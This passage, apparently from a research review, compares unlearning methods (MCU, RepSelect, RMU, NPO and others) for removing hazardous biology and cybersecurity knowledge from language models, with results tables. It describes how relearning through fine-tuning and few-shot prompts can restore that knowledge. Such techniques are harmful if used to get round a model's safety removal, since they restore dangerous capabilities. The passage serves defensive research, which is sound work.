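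The argument depends on small weight changes and plain gradient descent, and optimisers that rescale each step could narrow the difference. The argument also implies a drawback, since in this example a change along the minor component must be ten times as large to affect the output as much.

### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), projects the dominant directions out of the activation before computing the unlearning loss. For RMU, the first term becomes

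‖h(x_f) − UUᵀh(x_f) − r‖²

where the columns of U span the average activation and the top K − 1 principal components. Unlike concept erasure, MCU leaves those directions in the model and uses the projection to push the changes into the others.

To test MCU, Xiao and colleagues unlearned a set of questions, retrained the model on material for 80% of them, and measured accuracy (the average probability of the correct option) on the other 20%. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers to right angles with their original values. Some versions also used CIR, which removes common directions from the weight changes.

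| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
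| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. Adding MCU to RMU lowered the scores after retraining by only about one point, while adding it to RMU and CIR lowered them by 7 to 8 points. The best combination for biology included MCU, but SAM did better on cybersecurity. These differences are uncertain because the held-out sets contain only about 29 biology and 41 cybersecurity questions.

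Some methods also started with lower accuracy than others, which makes the rise after retraining hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared versions of MLP Breaking with CIR that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining. MCU still lowered the score after retraining, from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology and from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity. Xiao and colleagues did not test prompt attacks.

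### Which directions to leave out of the loss

MCU might work because it leaves out the dominant directions, or because leaving out any directions helps. Xiao and colleagues compared several choices of which directions to leave out, adding each to MLP Breaking with CIR. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

| Directions left out of the loss | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 37.2% |
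| Average and top components (MCU) | 26.4% | 31.6% |
| Same number of middle components | 29.3% | 36.9% |
| Same number of random directions | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Top components without the average | 35.4% | 31.7% |
| SVD without subtracting the average | 29.2% | 31.1% |

Leaving out middle or random directions made almost no difference, which supports the claim that the dominant directions matter. This is a better test than the recovery ratios because it changes the training and measures the result.

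Xiao and colleagues also conclude that including the average is critical, but the evidence for this is mixed. On cybersecurity, all three ways of building the dominant subspace gave nearly the same retrained score. On biology, omitting the average made the result worse than using no MCU, but so did including it with only one principal component. Using one component gave 36.7%, compared with 24.3% for three. With so few questions, these differences may be due to chance.

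### RepSelect

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis from weight gradients. Most of MCU's benefit depends on CIR, which Sondej and Yang also developed, so the two lines of evidence are not fully independent.

RepSelect first trains a temporary adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It then adds up the weight gradients over the forget set and applies singular value decomposition. The gradient for one token is the product of the activation entering a layer and a vector saying how the layer's output should change, so this gives directions for both. RepSelect attenuates the proposed weight change along the top 512 directions on each side, with a separate fraction for each direction:

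1 − s_min/sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the direction's singular value and s_min is the smallest of the 512 singular values. A direction whose singular value is 100 times s_min loses 99% of its contribution to the weight change, while the weakest direction loses none. The model is then changed in a single update.

Sondej and colleagues measured how much of the weight change in Llama-3.1-8B fell along the leading directions of the forget activations. When they fine-tuned the model on forget texts, as an attacker would, 34% of the change they measured fell in the top 50 directions. The share was 33% to 41% for the other unlearning methods they compared, and about 6% for RepSelect. The overlap between fine-tuning and the other methods is consistent with their unlearning being easy to reverse, though two changes in the same subspace need not cancel each other.

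Measurements by Sondej and colleagues show that the dominant directions distinguish forget texts from retain texts better than the minor ones do, which conflicts with their additional claim that the dominant directions are not specific to the forget set. The top ten directions held 19.3% of the variance of forget activations and 4.5% of the variance of retain activations, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400 the ratio was 1.4. Changing the dominant directions is still harmful, because retain texts also vary more along each of them than along any single minor direction.

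They tested prompts, which Xiao and colleagues did not. They put five solved biology questions before each test question and measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B favoured the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.517 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 |

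Five examples completely reversed the effect of NPO and of UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted versions of its own outputs. They did not change RepSelect's score, but it was already zero without them. The paper describes the measure in one place as accuracy and in another as the typical probability of each token in the correct answer. A model with no knowledge of biology would score above zero on either, since it would sometimes guess correctly and would give plausible words some probability. RepSelect has therefore probably made the correct answers less likely than they would be for such a model. Sondej and colleagues also chose each method's settings to minimise this score with the five examples in place, so the result describes the best case for every method.

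The relearning test by Sondej and colleagues is more informative. Answer probability fell from 16.0% in the original model to 2.0% after RepSelect, and ten rounds of training on related questions raised it only to 3.8%. With NPO, it was 13.7% after unlearning and 14.8% after relearning. NPO had removed little, because Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount, so there was little to relearn, as in Ronchetti's relearning test of OBU. When they allowed up to 30 times as much disruption, the other methods still ended above 11%. At the original limit, the model scored 63.8% on MMLU after RepSelect, compared with 64.0% before unlearning.

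RepSelect was less durable when the target was a tendency rather than knowledge. Unlearning lowered the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse from 15.6% to 12.8%, but retraining raised it to 17.8%.

### When the easiest directions to find are the least durable

The common ways of finding a concept subspace favour dominant directions. Singular value decomposition picks them first by design, and the difference of class means tends to lie along them. Sondej and colleagues found that, in three models, the ten highest-variance directions were 22 to 75 times as closely aligned with that difference as the ten lowest-variance directions they analysed. The directions a developer can find most easily may therefore be the ones whose removal an attacker can reverse with the least effort.

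Two experiments test part of this idea. Xiao and colleagues compared dominant, middle and random directions, and Sondej and colleagues restricted the weight change to one band of directions at a time. In the second experiment, changes in lower-variance bands generally removed more and survived retraining better. For animal abuse in Qwen3.5-9B, changes in higher-variance bands removed more at first, but retraining undid more of that removal. The recovery ratios, the overlap between updates and the alignment with the class means only suggest the same conclusion, because none of them comes from an experiment that varied the choice of directions and measured the effect.

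Both experiments concern where training changes a model, and neither projects out a concept subspace. But the linear-layer argument suggests that if a projection were folded into the weights, retraining on related texts would rebuild the deleted response fastest along the directions with the most variance.

Removing minor directions instead of dominant ones would not solve the problem. Linear guardedness requires removing the difference of class means, wherever it lies, so a developer would have to remove minor directions in addition to the dominant ones. Minor directions are also harder to estimate, and there are thousands to choose from. A direct test would project a dominant subspace out of one copy of a model and a minor subspace out of another, adjust the sizes of the subspaces until both copies had the same hazardous score, and retrain both copies on the same texts.
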